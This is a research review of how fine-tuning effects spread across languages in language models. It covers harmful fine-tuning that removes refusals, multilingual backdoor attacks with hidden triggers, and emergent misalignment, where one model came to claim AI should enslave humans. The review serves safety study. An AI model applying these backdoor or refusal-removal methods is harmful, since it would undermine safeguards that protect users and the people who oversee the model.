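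With hosted fine-tuning services, customers send training data to a company and never hold the weights. The company can screen the data, so plainly harmful examples may never reach the model. The closest published results for these services involve other kinds of training. In *Tongue-Tied*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) had a hosted OpenAI model trained on harmless text in a language new to it. The model then gave unsafe answers to 7 of 100 harmful requests in English and 31 in the new language. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes work in which a hidden trigger planted in GPT-4o in one language also worked in dozens of others. Both suggest that fine-tuning can have effects across languages on hosted models. Neither measures how openly harmful examples in one language, if they got past the screening, would affect refusals in the others.

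### Defences outside the language they were built for

If harmful training spreads so readily, a defence has to work in every language an attacker might train in. Poppi and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, all existing work on defending models against harmful fine-tuning had focused on English. Hossain and colleagues have since tested seven such defences on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models by repeating a set of attacks that includes the French attack. Most of the defences try to make refusals harder to train away. None withstood all the attacks while leaving the model useful.

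The published averages combine the French attack with the other malicious attacks, but they suggest that four of the defences did not block it completely. With these defences, the average harmfulness score on the safety-trained Llama 3 and on Qwen3-8B stayed within 0.04 of the undefended model's. That average covers six or seven attacks with typical scores around 0.8, so blocking the French attack completely would have lowered it by more than 0.1, unless the other scores had risen to compensate. The four defences may still have given partial protection. Another defence, TAR, lowered the average on Llama 3 from 0.85 to 0.79. However, an openly released Llama 3 with TAR had lost much of its general ability before any attack, scoring 0.18 on the exam against about 0.45 for the undefended model.

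Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a different approach, removing risky examples before training, in *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*. Their filter, MMSafe, compares a model's internal activations on each candidate example with its activations on known safe and unsafe exchanges, then ranks the candidates by how close they are to the unsafe ones. The researchers fine-tuned four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on the lowest-risk fifth of two multilingual datasets and compared them with models trained on randomly chosen examples. Across three safety tests in 16 languages, the models trained on filtered data gave 60.7% fewer harmful answers on average.

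That average combines a reduction of about 82% for a collection in 12 languages, all of it already labelled safe, with one of only about 39% for a general collection in 65 languages. The number of languages could explain part of the difference, but the collections also differ in content. MMSafe learns language-specific signals for 18 languages and uses a single shared signal for the rest, and Li and colleagues warn of possible bias in lower-resource and unseen languages. They also tested only harmless training data. The filter might catch openly harmful examples more easily, or an attacker might write examples to escape it.

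Two other defences show how much the evaluation language can matter, though neither addresses harmful fine-tuning. *AnchorRep* (2026) builds a defence against adversarial prompts from a refusal direction found with English text. It was tested on 100 harmful prompts translated into Spanish and Chinese. Mistral-7B had given harmful answers to 12% of the Spanish prompts, and the defence closed most of that safety gap. All the answers were checked by hand and none were garbled, so incoherent output does not explain the improvement in Spanish. However, Spanish and Chinese are comparatively easy cases.

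The results are less encouraging in languages the models handle less well. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) tested models in Swahili and Javanese after fine-tuning that was meant to make them safer but included neither language. Llama-3-8B became slightly safer, with successful attacks falling by about 3%, but Qwen3-8B became less safe. Before the fine-tuning, 87% of Qwen3-8B's Swahili answers were invalid, and as its answers became more coherent, more of them were harmful.

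## Harmless data, narrow harmful data and hidden triggers: does everything spread?

In the nine-language experiment by Poppi and colleagues, harmful fine-tuning in any one language raised violation rates in all the others. This spread may be specific to refusals, or anything a model learns in fine-tuning may spread the same way, because the model uses the same weights for all its languages. Researchers have also trained models on harmless data, on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, and on examples that plant a hidden trigger, and looked for effects in other languages. Their results vary far more than those for openly harmful training.

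### Harmless data in nine languages

Hawkins and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 everyday requests and answers in English, and checked by hand that none concerned safety. Gemini then translated the set into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. The researchers fine-tuned six small chat models on the set, one language at a time. The models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with two each from Google's Gemma-3, Meta's Llama-3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 families. Including repeats, runs with different settings and the six originals, the study covers 357 models.

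Each model answered the 440 harmful requests of SORRY-Bench, a test with 44 topics, in English and in its own training language. The study therefore measures how training in Hindi affects answers in English, but not in Greek. Models trained in English took the test only in English, so the study doesn't measure spread from English to other languages.

The largest rise the researchers highlight was in Gemma-3-4B, which complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese after training on the harmless Portuguese data as it had before. English training hardly changed its English answers, and training in other languages generally made it comply less often in English. A developer who checked only the English answers could have missed the damage or thought the model had become safer.

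The results for Llama-3.2-3B were different. Its compliance rate in English rose after training in any of the nine languages. Its compliance rate in the training language rose for Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish, but not for Chinese, Danish, Greek, Irish or Tagalog.

For the smallest model in each family, the paper gives exact rates for Portuguese and Hindi training, which can be used to calculate a transfer ratio from the training language to English.

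| Model | Training language | Rate in training language | Rate in English | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 17.7% to 60.3% | 30.2% to 72.0% | 0.98 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 16.6% to 42.0% | 30.2% to 76.8% | 1.83 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 13.2% to 25.8% | 34.5% to 49.5% | 1.19 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 23.0% to 13.7% | 34.5% to 50.5% | none (opposite changes) |
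| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 65.7% to 43.0% | 83.2% to 72.5% | 0.47 (falls) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 42.3% to 4.8% | 83.2% to 36.5% | 1.25 (falls) |

Openly harmful training raised violation rates in every language. Harmless training raised them in some models and lowered them in others, and Hindi training raised Llama-3.2-1B's rate in one test language and lowered it in the other. The effect wasn't always strongest in the training language. Hindi data raised Gemma-3-1B's English rate by 46.6 points, while English data raised it by 35.3. Llama-3.2-1B's English rate rose by 16.0 points with Hindi data and 3.9 with English data.

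The transfer ratio also depends heavily on training strength. In gentler runs on the same Portuguese data, Gemma-3-1B's rate rose by 24.8 points in Portuguese and 6.6 in English, a ratio of 0.27 instead of 0.98. With the Hindi data, stronger training roughly tripled the rise in English but left the rise in Hindi about the same.

### Broken models and lost refusals

Qwen3-0.6B probably did not become safer, although its compliance rate fell in both test languages after training in every language except Chinese. It also began to comply with fewer harmless requests, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning damaged the model in general. The 4.8% rate in Hindi may therefore reflect many answers that were too poor to count as compliance. In a limited set of longer training runs, compliance often fell to zero, which the researchers also attribute to collapse.

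Gemma-3-1B is a clearer case of lost refusals. Its compliance with harmful requests rose sharply while its compliance with harmless ones hardly changed, so it had not simply become readier to answer everything. (A model that already answers nearly every harmless request has little room to answer more, however.)

Developers can tell little about either problem from a model's general-ability scores after fine-tuning. The researchers tested the models on a short version of the MMLU exam and compared changes in the scores with changes in English compliance. In Gemma-3-1B, higher scores went with more compliance. In Llama-3.2-1B, compliance rose as scores fell. In both Qwen3 models and Gemma-3-4B, compliance generally fell while scores held steady or improved.

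The researchers ranked the nine training languages by the resources available online and found no significant correlation with the change in English compliance for any of the six models. For Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, the ranking did correlate significantly with the change in the training language itself, where compliance rose more in high-resource languages. Measurement error may explain part of that correlation. The software that translated answers back into English for the judge was accurate for at least 91% of sampled answers in six of the languages, but only 74% in Irish and Tagalog, so the judge may have missed some compliance in those two. The Irish training data also had more errors, with 17% of sampled examples mistranslated, compared with 2% or less in every other language.

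Hawkins and colleagues looked for a cause inside the models. At a layer about 80% of the way through each network, they subtracted the average activations on 44 harmless English prompts from the average on 44 harmful ones. This gave them a direction that separates the two kinds of prompt, and they measured how far fine-tuning had shifted it. English training shifted it furthest in five of the six models, yet English-trained models often stayed closest to their original compliance rates. Training in other languages often shifted the direction less but changed behaviour more. Small shifts went with the largest rises in compliance in both Llama models, and with more refusals in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. The smallest Gemma and Qwen models showed no consistent pattern.

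The researchers suggest that a small shift leaves a model in an uncertain state, in which some architectures comply and others refuse. The measurements don't test this directly, because the main analysis records how far the direction moved but not which way. English-trained models are also clearly separated from all the others in the data, so they alone may produce much of the correlation. It is safer to conclude that the size of an internal change is a poor guide to its effect on refusals.

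A smaller set of runs tested larger models, with gentler training in English and Hindi only. Llama-3.1-8B complied more often in English after training in either language, and more after English training than after Hindi training, whereas the order was reversed in Llama-3.2-1B. Qwen models of 8 and 14 billion parameters complied less often. The variation between families therefore persists at these sizes, but these runs don't show whether it does in much larger models.

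Even in English, fine-tuning the same model on harmless data can make it refuse harmful requests more or less often. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey that also ran its own experiments, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 5,000 everyday instructions. The model's refusal rate on 100 harmful requests rose from 82% to 95%, whereas every harmless dataset that Hawkins and colleagues used had made the same model comply more. The two studies used different training data and test requests, and either could explain the different results. The survey also tested a method designed to remove refusals using only harmless examples, and the refusal rate on a smaller set of requests fell from 74% to 6%. Training on harmless data therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will keep refusing harmful requests, and the effect depends on much more than the data's language.

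### Narrow bad behaviour

Harmful fine-tuning usually teaches a model to comply with many kinds of dangerous request. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained a model on a much narrower behaviour, writing insecure code without telling the user. When given prompts unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and claimed that AI should enslave humans. This effect, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour elsewhere, is called *emergent misalignment*.

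*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) reports that experts surveyed in advance failed to predict the result. Its proposed explanation is that a model can learn the narrow behaviour alone, but a general change for the worse is more stable and more efficient. If so, one might expect the general change to cross languages too, since a model that answered badly only in English would have learned another restriction.

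In *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* (2026), da Matta, Adesina and colleagues fine-tuned Cohere's Tiny Aya on English data that they describe as "insecure text" and tested it in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba. Misalignment appeared in all eight languages, but unevenly. This is one of the few studies of harmful training to include Hausa and Yoruba.

It is unclear how uneven the spread was. Cohere's *Tiny Aya in the wild* (2026) reported that the strength of transfer varied significantly between language pairs, and announced in July that the team would soon make its work public. Without rates for each language, nobody can calculate a transfer ratio or compare the spread with that of openly harmful training. Confused answers will also need a separate count, since they were common when Cohere Labs' volunteers tested Tiny Aya.

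Da Matta and colleagues also found what appears to be a shared misalignment direction inside the model. Transfer was strongest in the languages whose internal representations overlapped most with it. This finding fits earlier work in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, where Soligo, Turner and colleagues extracted a direction from one misaligned model and used it to suppress misalignment in others trained on different data. But it seems to conflict with *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, where Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) deny that any general direction transfers across such models.

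Li, Dai and colleagues compared directions from models trained on different kinds of bad data. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between those from bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. The format of the data seems to matter as much as its topic. In a Qwen model, when the researchers rewrote bad medical advice as code without changing its content, the resulting direction had a similarity of only 0.46 to the original. Subtracting the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made the model more misaligned.

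These findings are compatible with a direction shared across languages in Tiny Aya. Li, Dai and colleagues compared separate models fine-tuned on different data, while da Matta and colleagues compared languages within a model trained on English data. Different training sets could each produce a different direction that works in both Hindi and Turkish. The Tiny Aya result supports a link between languages after one kind of training, but it doesn't show that all misaligned models share a direction for bad behaviour.

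*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* offers a different way to predict the spread, which researchers could apply to languages. Before any harmful training, Li, Dai and colleagues ran 822 prompts through each original model and measured how far each prompt's activations lay from the average for the training prompts. After the training, a judge scored how evil the answers were. The further a prompt lay from the training data, the less evil the answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and evil score averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse ordering. For the original models, it was about −0.07.

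The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any single prompt. The researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported the layer with the best correlation. The judge's scores also correlated with human ratings at only 0.60. Even so, the pattern held in all 12 settings and across many layers, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

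Applied to languages, the distance account predicts that English training will do the most damage in languages whose prompts the original model places close to the English training data. Training on bad English advice might then harm the model's answers to a Portuguese request for advice more than its answers to an English coding question. This is an extrapolation, because Li, Dai and colleagues did not test languages. A simple test would be to translate one set of questions into the eight Tiny Aya languages, measure the distances before training, and check whether they predict the misalignment rates afterwards. This would also show whether distance explains the uneven spread better than overlap with the misalignment direction does.

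Misaligned behaviour can also depend on how a request is written within one language. A preliminary forum post, *Do LLMs condition safety behaviour on dialect*, suggests that one misaligned model behaved differently depending on the user's dialect of English. Features of the language may therefore set off bad behaviour, much as a hidden trigger does.

### Hidden triggers

A *backdoor* is a response that a model learns to give only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a certain word or topic. Otherwise, the model behaves normally. Someone can plant a backdoor by altering some of the model's training examples. If altered examples in one language also create a backdoor in others, a company that inspects only its English data could miss it.

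*TUBA* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that this happens on a large scale. The main experiments used BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, and twelve European and Asian languages. The researchers planted three kinds of response: a fixed hateful sentence, a refusal of a reasonable request, and a brand name inserted in an ordinary answer. They report success rates above 90% in more than seven of the twelve languages across various scenarios. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the average was 99% across 26 languages.

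BLOOM's results varied much more between languages when the researchers altered examples in a single language. The hateful sentence appeared in over 99% of triggered tests in that language, but it spread to other languages mainly when the altered examples were in Russian, Japanese, Vietnamese or Chinese. When the researchers altered both Portuguese and Vietnamese examples, the average reached 71.3%, and English, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese all exceeded 98%. If that average includes the two altered languages at close to 100%, the other ten averaged about 66%, so some of them must have been well below 98%.

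How well a backdoor spread also depended on the kind of response. A fixed English sentence is the same output whatever the language of the request, but refusals spread less well when the model had to write them in the user's language. Brand names spread even less well, and with only one altered language they spread poorly to every language except English and Spanish. Even with two altered languages, they mostly failed to spread to German, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Thai. None of these five is among the languages that He and colleagues list as part of BLOOM's pretraining, which suggests that a backdoor spreads more easily to languages the model handles well. Russian fits this explanation poorly, because the hateful sentence spread to it almost perfectly.

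Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025), in *Char-mander Buse mBackdoor!*, used a simpler task. They trained three models to label the toxicity of text in six languages and planted a trigger that made neutral text receive a toxic label. The paper reports average cross-lingual transfer of 71.6% for Gemma-7B, 18.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and 13.5% for Aya Expanse 8B. These averages overstate the spread because they include tests in which the training and evaluation languages were the same. The paper's full grid of results allows separate averages for same-language and cross-language tests.

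| Model | Reported average | Same language | Different language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 71.6% | 97.5% | 66.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4% | 55.6% | 10.9% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 13.5% | 74.8% | 1.2% |

Aya's apparent transfer nearly disappears when the same-language tests are removed. Training in German produced the toxic label in 12.4% of Portuguese tests, and no other pair of different languages exceeded 1.6%. Aya did learn the backdoor, which worked well in each training language. Aya Expanse is multilingual by design, so the weak transfer counts against the idea that a backdoor spreads in any model built to share its representations across languages.

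How well a backdoor spreads between two languages also depends on which one it was planted in. In Gemma, a backdoor planted in English worked in 92.6% of Hindi tests, while one planted in Hindi worked in only 0.4% of English tests. The Hindi backdoor worked in 86.6% of Hindi tests, so its failure in English wasn't due to a weak backdoor. A Hindi backdoor did spread in Llama-3.1-8B, where it worked in 36.4% of German tests. Beniwal and colleagues attribute the differences to model architecture and the mix of languages in pretraining, but testing three models isn't enough to separate these causes.

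*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports the clearest negative result, from experiments that included a simplified version of TUBA. The researchers used English, Chinese and French examples, altering either the English or the Chinese ones with one of two methods. They trained three base models of 1 to 4 billion parameters and tested each in the two languages whose examples were unaltered. The planted response appeared in none of the 24 combinations of altered language, method, model and test language. The researchers doubt that poor data was the reason, because a method that produced more natural text did no better. They suggest that such small models don't link their languages well enough, and point out that in TUBA the spread grew with BLOOM's size.

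Some of the 24 zeros carry little information. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the altered English examples produced the planted response in at most 1.0% of English tests, so there was almost nothing to spread to Chinese and French. The backdoors planted in Chinese worked far more often in Chinese, so their failure to reach English and French is better evidence against spread.

The test also used the version of the attack that had spread least in TUBA, with a brand name as the planted response and one altered language at a time. Many of TUBA's highest rates came from attacks that used a fixed sentence, two altered languages or a far more capable model. The 0% result therefore contradicts TUBA less than TUBA's headline rate of over 90% suggests. Across the studies, spread from a single language is unreliable. They don't show whether the 0% result is due to the model's size, the type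 of response or the training data.

Small size doesn't prevent every effect from crossing languages. Hindi training on harmless data changed the English refusals of Llama-3.2-1B, a model as small as the smallest in the backdoor test. But that model already tended to refuse in English, so the Hindi training only had to disrupt an existing behaviour. For a backdoor to spread, the model must recognise the trigger in a new language and produce a response it has never given in that language. This difference may explain why training in one language can remove refusals in another more easily than it can spread a backdoor, though no study has tested both effects on the same model with equally strong training.

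### Which kinds of training spread evenly

The effects of openly harmful training come closest to spreading evenly across languages. They varied in size, but in the published grids the training consistently made answers more harmful. Narrow harmful training also affected every language tested on Tiny Aya, with differences reported as significant in the published summaries. The effects of harmless training often carry over into English, but the model may comply more, refuse more or break. The spread of backdoors ranges from nearly complete in GPT-4o to almost none in Aya Expanse.

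Updating shared weights does not by itself explain why harmful fine-tuning spreads across languages. The Aya Expanse backdoor did not reach other languages, and harmless data moved Llama-3.2-1B in opposite directions in English and Hindi. Spread is not unique to refusals either, since an arbitrary response planted in GPT-4o spread across 26 languages. But refusals seem unusually easy to remove in many languages at once, perhaps because a safety-trained model already refuses in those languages and the fine-tuning only needs to weaken something those refusals share.

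## Safety training in one language: how far refusals spread

In an early test of how far new refusals spread, *The Language Barrier* started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model, which had received no safety training. The researchers machine-translated HH-RLHF, an English collection of human preferences between safer and less safe answers, into nine other languages. The resulting data covered five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu).

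### A base model trained in all ten languages

In their main experiment, the researchers trained on all ten languages at once, with the same examples in each. They compared the results with Llama 2's official chat model, which Meta had trained for safety. The harmful rate is again the share of relevant answers that are harmful, and the following rate is the share of all answers that are relevant.

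| Llama 2 7B | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Following rate, high-resource | Following rate, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.4% | 80.4% | 33.0% | 24.8% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| After RLHF as well | 66.0% | 78.0% | 33.8% | 23.6% |
| Meta's chat model | 35.6% | 57.0% | 90.8% | 36.8% |

The base model was about equally harmful in both groups, and the gap opened during safety training. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the harmful rate by 20 points in the high-resource languages and by about 10 in the low-resource ones. (The paper prints larger improvements for the high-resource languages, apparently because it subtracted their final rates from the low-resource starting rate.)

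RLHF started from the fine-tuned model and made it worse in both groups of languages. It undid nearly half of the improvement from fine-tuning in the high-resource languages and three-quarters of it in the low-resource ones. The RLHF row is weak evidence about whether safety spreads, because this round of RLHF failed even in languages the model knew well.

Meta's chat model was much safer but still had a 21-point gap between the groups. Meta had not disclosed which languages its safety data covered, so the gap could mean that safety training in English transferred poorly, or that the data included other high-resource languages but no low-resource ones. The chat model's 30% harmful rate in English also looks high, since Yang and colleagues had found no violating answers when they asked the 13-billion-parameter version 200 English questions. The two studies used different requests and judges,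 so the comparisons between languages are more useful than the absolute rates.

### English alone and Kamba alone

The researchers also trained the base model in one language at a time. They conclude that training in a high-resource language helps only high-resource languages, and that training in a low-resource language helps neither group. The harmful rates for English and Kamba training fit this pattern less clearly.

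| Tested in | Base model | After training in English | After training in Kamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86% | 43% | 79% |
| Chinese | 76% | 68% | 71% |
| Spanish | 79% | 73% | 78% |
| Portuguese | 76% | 68% | 78% |
| French | 70% | 76% | 68% |
| Mongolian | 83% | 85% | 84% |
| Kamba | 74% | 76% | 75% |
| Igbo | 82% | 80% | 83% |
| Hausa | 89% | 85% | 87% |
| Urdu | 74% | 72% | 76% |

English training halved the harmful rate in English, a fall of 43 points. The rate fell by 8 points in Chinese and Portuguese and 6 in Spanish, and it rose by 6 in French. The transfer ratio is therefore 0.19 for Chinese and Portuguese, 0.14 for Spanish and negative for French. In the five low-resource languages the average fell by less than a point, from 80.4% to 79.6%. (The paper prints 81.6% for the second average, but its own five figures give 79.6%.)

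Even the modest falls in Chinese, Spanish and Portuguese are uncertain. If the researchers used all 520 AdvBench requests, only about 200 Chinese answers were relevant in each test, which makes the standard error of the difference between the two rates about 4.5 points. The fall in English is far too large to be due to chance, but any one of the changes in the other nine languages could be.

Safety training in Kamba had no measurable effect in Kamba. Its largest effect was a 7-point fall in English, which could also be due to chance. The model may have known too little Kamba to learn from the examples, or the examples may have been poor, since a fairly small translation model had produced them and nobody had checked its Kamba.

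Multiplying the two rates for English training gives the share of all requests that got each kind of answer. In English, refusals rose from about 4% of all answers to 26%, while harmful answers fell only from 22% to 19%. Most of the new refusals seem to have replaced irrelevant answers. In Chinese, refusals rose from 9% to 13%. By either measure, English training taught the model to refuse in English but increased refusals very little in other languages.

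Later papers, including *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024), cite these experiments as evidence that training a model to refuse malicious instructions generalises poorly from one language to others, even to a high-resource language such as Chinese. The 8-point fall in Chinese supports this for Llama 2. But it is weak evidence about language models in general, because the 7-billion-parameter model tested was pretrained on little non-English text and gave irrelevant answers to most of the test requests.

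### Is weak pretraining the cause?

*The Language Barrier* traces the gap to pretraining, and Lemofouet and colleagues found several later studies that also treat uneven pretraining as the main bottleneck. This explanation has some support, because the translated training set had equal amounts of data in every language. A shortage of safety examples therefore cannot explain why the low-resource languages gained half as much. The difference must come from the model's grasp of those languages or the quality of the examples.

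The researchers found more direct evidence by testing the reward model they had trained for RLHF. They gave it pairs of answers and counted how often it scored the better one higher. It was right 63.3% of the time in the high-resource languages and 49.4% in the low-resource ones. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Optimising a language model against scores no more accurate than guesses cannot teach it which answers are safe in a low-resource language such as Hausa. Adding a training method meant to make the reward model more consistent raised the low-resource figure only to 49.9%.

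The reward model, which was built on Llama, could not tell safe answers from harmful ones in low-resource languages, even after training on translated examples. This explains why RLHF failed in those languages, but not why supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward model, also left a gap. The failure is relevant to supervised fine-tuning only as a sign that Llama has a wider problem telling safe and harmful answers apart in these languages. Bad translations could have produced the same result by blurring the difference between the two answers in a pair.

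Newer reward models fail in a similar way. *RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B with a question about hotwiring cars, paired with a safe answer and an unsafe one. The safe answer scored higher in English and Hindi, but in Bodo, a language of north-east India, the unsafe answer scored higher (−2.45, against −3.64 for the safe one). Training a model on these Bodo scores would have rewarded the unsafe answer.

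The reward models' accuracy was also poor. The researchers translated three English preference sets into four low- or medium-resource Indian languages and corrected the translations by hand. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety set, the Llama-3.1 reward model was right 54.3% of the time in Bodo, 43.8% in Santali, 47.9% in Manipuri and 62.5% in Odia. Because the translations were corrected by hand, bad translation is a less likely explanation for the low accuracy than it was in *The Language Barrier*. The reward models also did little better than chance on WebGPT, which covers the quality of answers to ordinary questions, so they seem to struggle with these languages in general rather than with safety in particular.

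Ghosal and colleagues improved the reward model's scores without retraining it by adding labelled examples from better-resourced Indian languages, such as Hindi and Bengali, to each request before scoring it. Accuracy on the safety set rose from 43.8% to 67.9% in Santali and from 54.3% to 64.3% in Bodo. This suggests that the reward model already contained some usable information about both languages that it did not normally apply. However, the software that chose the examples was trained on labelled data in the target language, and it picked examples that raised the scores of good answers and lowered those of bad ones, so some of the improvement may come from that software.

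A better test of the pretraining explanation is to add multilingual pretraining and see whether the gap between low- and high-resource languages closes. *The Language Barrier* applied the same ten-language fine-tuning to ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on multilingual text. ALMA's harmful rate was 68.2% in low-resource languages and 55.0% in high-resource ones, compared with 70.6% and 57.4% for ordinary Llama 2. Both rates fell by 2.4 points, so the gap stayed at 13.2 points. The paper presents the low-resource result as evidence that more multilingual pretraining helps, but an equal drop in both groups is no evidence that scarce low-resource text caused the gap, although the extra text may have been too little to narrow it.

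Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, give an example in which a model correctly answers a general-knowledge question in a lower-resource language and then complies with a harmful request in the same language. They conclude that limited understanding cannot fully explain the compliance, and that the harmful request fails to reach the parts of the model that produce refusals. One example is limited evidence, since a model may understand a simple factual question and still miss the intent behind a more complicated request. Still, the example is a reason not to assume that models fail to refuse only because they misunderstand the request.

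"Weak pretraining" can also refer to two problems. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a study of prompts that mix languages, points out that a model might fail to recognise a harmful request because it saw little pretraining text in that language, or might recognise the request but fail to refuse it because it saw little safety data in that language. The study tested neither possibility, and telling them apart would require models whose training data in each language is known. *The Language Barrier* held the safety data equal but varied pretraining only once, with ALMA. Its explanation is plausible for Kamba and Hausa but still mostly untested.

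### English-only training on newer models

Recent experiments with Llama 3.1 give a much more favourable result for English. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) built RefusEU, a dataset of harmful requests in twelve European languages, including English, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. They used DPO to train a model to prefer the refusals. The English-only condition used 2,889 training examples. The test had 1,400 requests per language, spread evenly over 14 kinds of harm.

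The researchers started with safety-trained Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters rather than base models. Other developers had already removed the refusal direction from these models, so they complied with most harmful requests. The table gives the violation rates before and after the English-only training.

| Tested in | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
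| English | 74.7% | 0.9% | 81.1% | 0.1% |
| German | 26.2% | 1.7% | 49.8% | 1.4% |
| French | 49.7% | 4.3% | 55.1% | 0.4% |
| Polish | 79.0% | 2.0% | 88.9% | 2.1% |
| Slovak | 62.1% | 3.6% | 72.1% | 13.5% |
| Slovenian | 58.2% | 2.1% | 73.3% | 19.8% |
| Lithuanian | 41.9% | 3.4% | 50.4% | 8.2% |
| Latvian | 53.9% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 7.5% |

On the 8B model, safety training in English removed at least 88% of the harmful answers in every language. The transfer ratio for Latvian is only 0.65 because its harmful-answer rate started at 53.9%, lower than English's, and so could not fall as much. In Slovenian and Latvian, the retrained model was much safer than Meta's original 8B chat model, which gave harmful answers to about a third of the requests in each language.

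The abstract nonetheless says that English-only training is insufficient for safety in other languages, and the 70B results support this best. After English training, the 70B model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of Slovenian requests and 13.5% of Slovak ones, compared with 7.4% and 2.4% for Meta's original model. Its average rate of harmful answers across the six lower-resource languages was 9.1% after training on English alone and 0.8% after training on all twelve languages. For the 8B model, English alone did better, with an average of 3.3%, compared with 6.0% for the twelve-language mix, which had twelve times as many examples.

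Surprisingly, refusals spread less well in the larger model, even though it knows these languages better. The language of the answers may be part of the reason. After English-only training, the share of the 8B model's answers that were in the language of the question fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, while the 70B model still answered almost entirely in the user's language. The smaller model may have learned to switch to English and refuse there, which is easier than refusing in Slovenian. This is a guess, but researchers could check it by counting refusals separately for English and Slovenian answers. A refusal in the wrong language still withholds the harmful content, though it is less useful to someone who can't read it.

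Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained a separate copy of the 8B model in each of the other eleven languages. Training in a smaller language could also make the model refuse more often. Latvian training lowered the violation rate in Latvian from 53.9% to 8.1%, whereas Kamba training had not lowered the rate in Kamba. But the effect spread less well from Latvian than from English. After Latvian training, the violation rate was still 35% in English and 33% in Polish. In seven of the eleven languages, including Latvian, English examples worked better than examples in the language itself.

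The researchers also report that refusals spread more easily between related languages. Spanish and Portuguese fit this pattern, since training in either left the other at about 2%. But training in Latvian left Lithuanian, a closely related language, at 18.0%, three times the rate after training in French. Training in French left Latvian at 7.3%, while training in Italian, which is related to French, left it at 25.8%. Each training language had only one run, so some of these differences are probably due to the particular run or dataset.

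Several things could explain why English training spread so much further here than in *The Language Barrier*, and the starting model is probably the most important. Meta had already trained these models to refuse, and removing the refusal direction may have left much of that training in place, including the ability to recognise harmful requests in many languages. English examples would then only have had to restore a behaviour the models once had. Llama 3.1 was also trained on far more multilingual text than Llama 2, and even Latvian has much more text online than Kamba. The RefusEU training and test requests came from the same generator and covered the same kinds of harm, which makes the test easier.

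Some of the apparent spread of safety may also be over-refusal. All the RefusEU training examples teach the model to refuse, and the evaluation did not include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. General-knowledge scores hardly changed, so the training did not break the models, but a multiple-choice exam would not detect over-refusal.

Miao and colleagues tested English-only safety training on a model whose refusals had not been removed. Their method updates less than 1% of a model's parameters, chosen because they seem to contribute to refusals in both English and other languages. With only English training data, it lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate from about 33% to 6% on translated AdvBench requests, and from about 44% to 23% on MultiJail. The averages before and after may not cover exactly the same languages. The method also uses examples in the other languages to choose which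 parameters to update, so it does not rely on English data alone. Still, the result suggests that safety training in English can strengthen refusals in other languages when the model already has some refusals in those languages.

Neuwinger and colleagues found that safety training in many languages at once also improved safety in languages absent from the training set, nearly as much as in those it included.

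### What developers report

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that, in Meta's experiments, safety knowledge in English did not readily transfer to other languages, partly because safety policies depend on local context. Some languages benefited from transfer, but others needed more safety data of their own, so Meta collected data for each language it supported. The report also warns that Llama 3 may still produce harmful content, particularly in languages other than English. It doesn't publish the rates behind its finding on transfer, so nobody outside Meta can calculate how much of the English improvement carried over.

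The untrained baselines in *Who Bridges Safety?* give a rough idea of how far Meta's safety training spreads beyond its eight languages. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.5% of AdvBench requests in English, 12.5% in Chinese, 19.2% in Korean, 40.1% in Bengali and 48.6% in Swahili. Of these languages, only English is among the eight. Refusals evidently spread to Chinese to a large extent and to Swahili much less, although the figures don't measure how often the model would have complied without any safety training.

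Google's Gemma-2-9B had a much smaller gap, with rates of 1.0% in English, 6.7% in Bengali and 5.2% in Swahili. That could mean its refusals transfer better, or that Google included more languages in its safety training.

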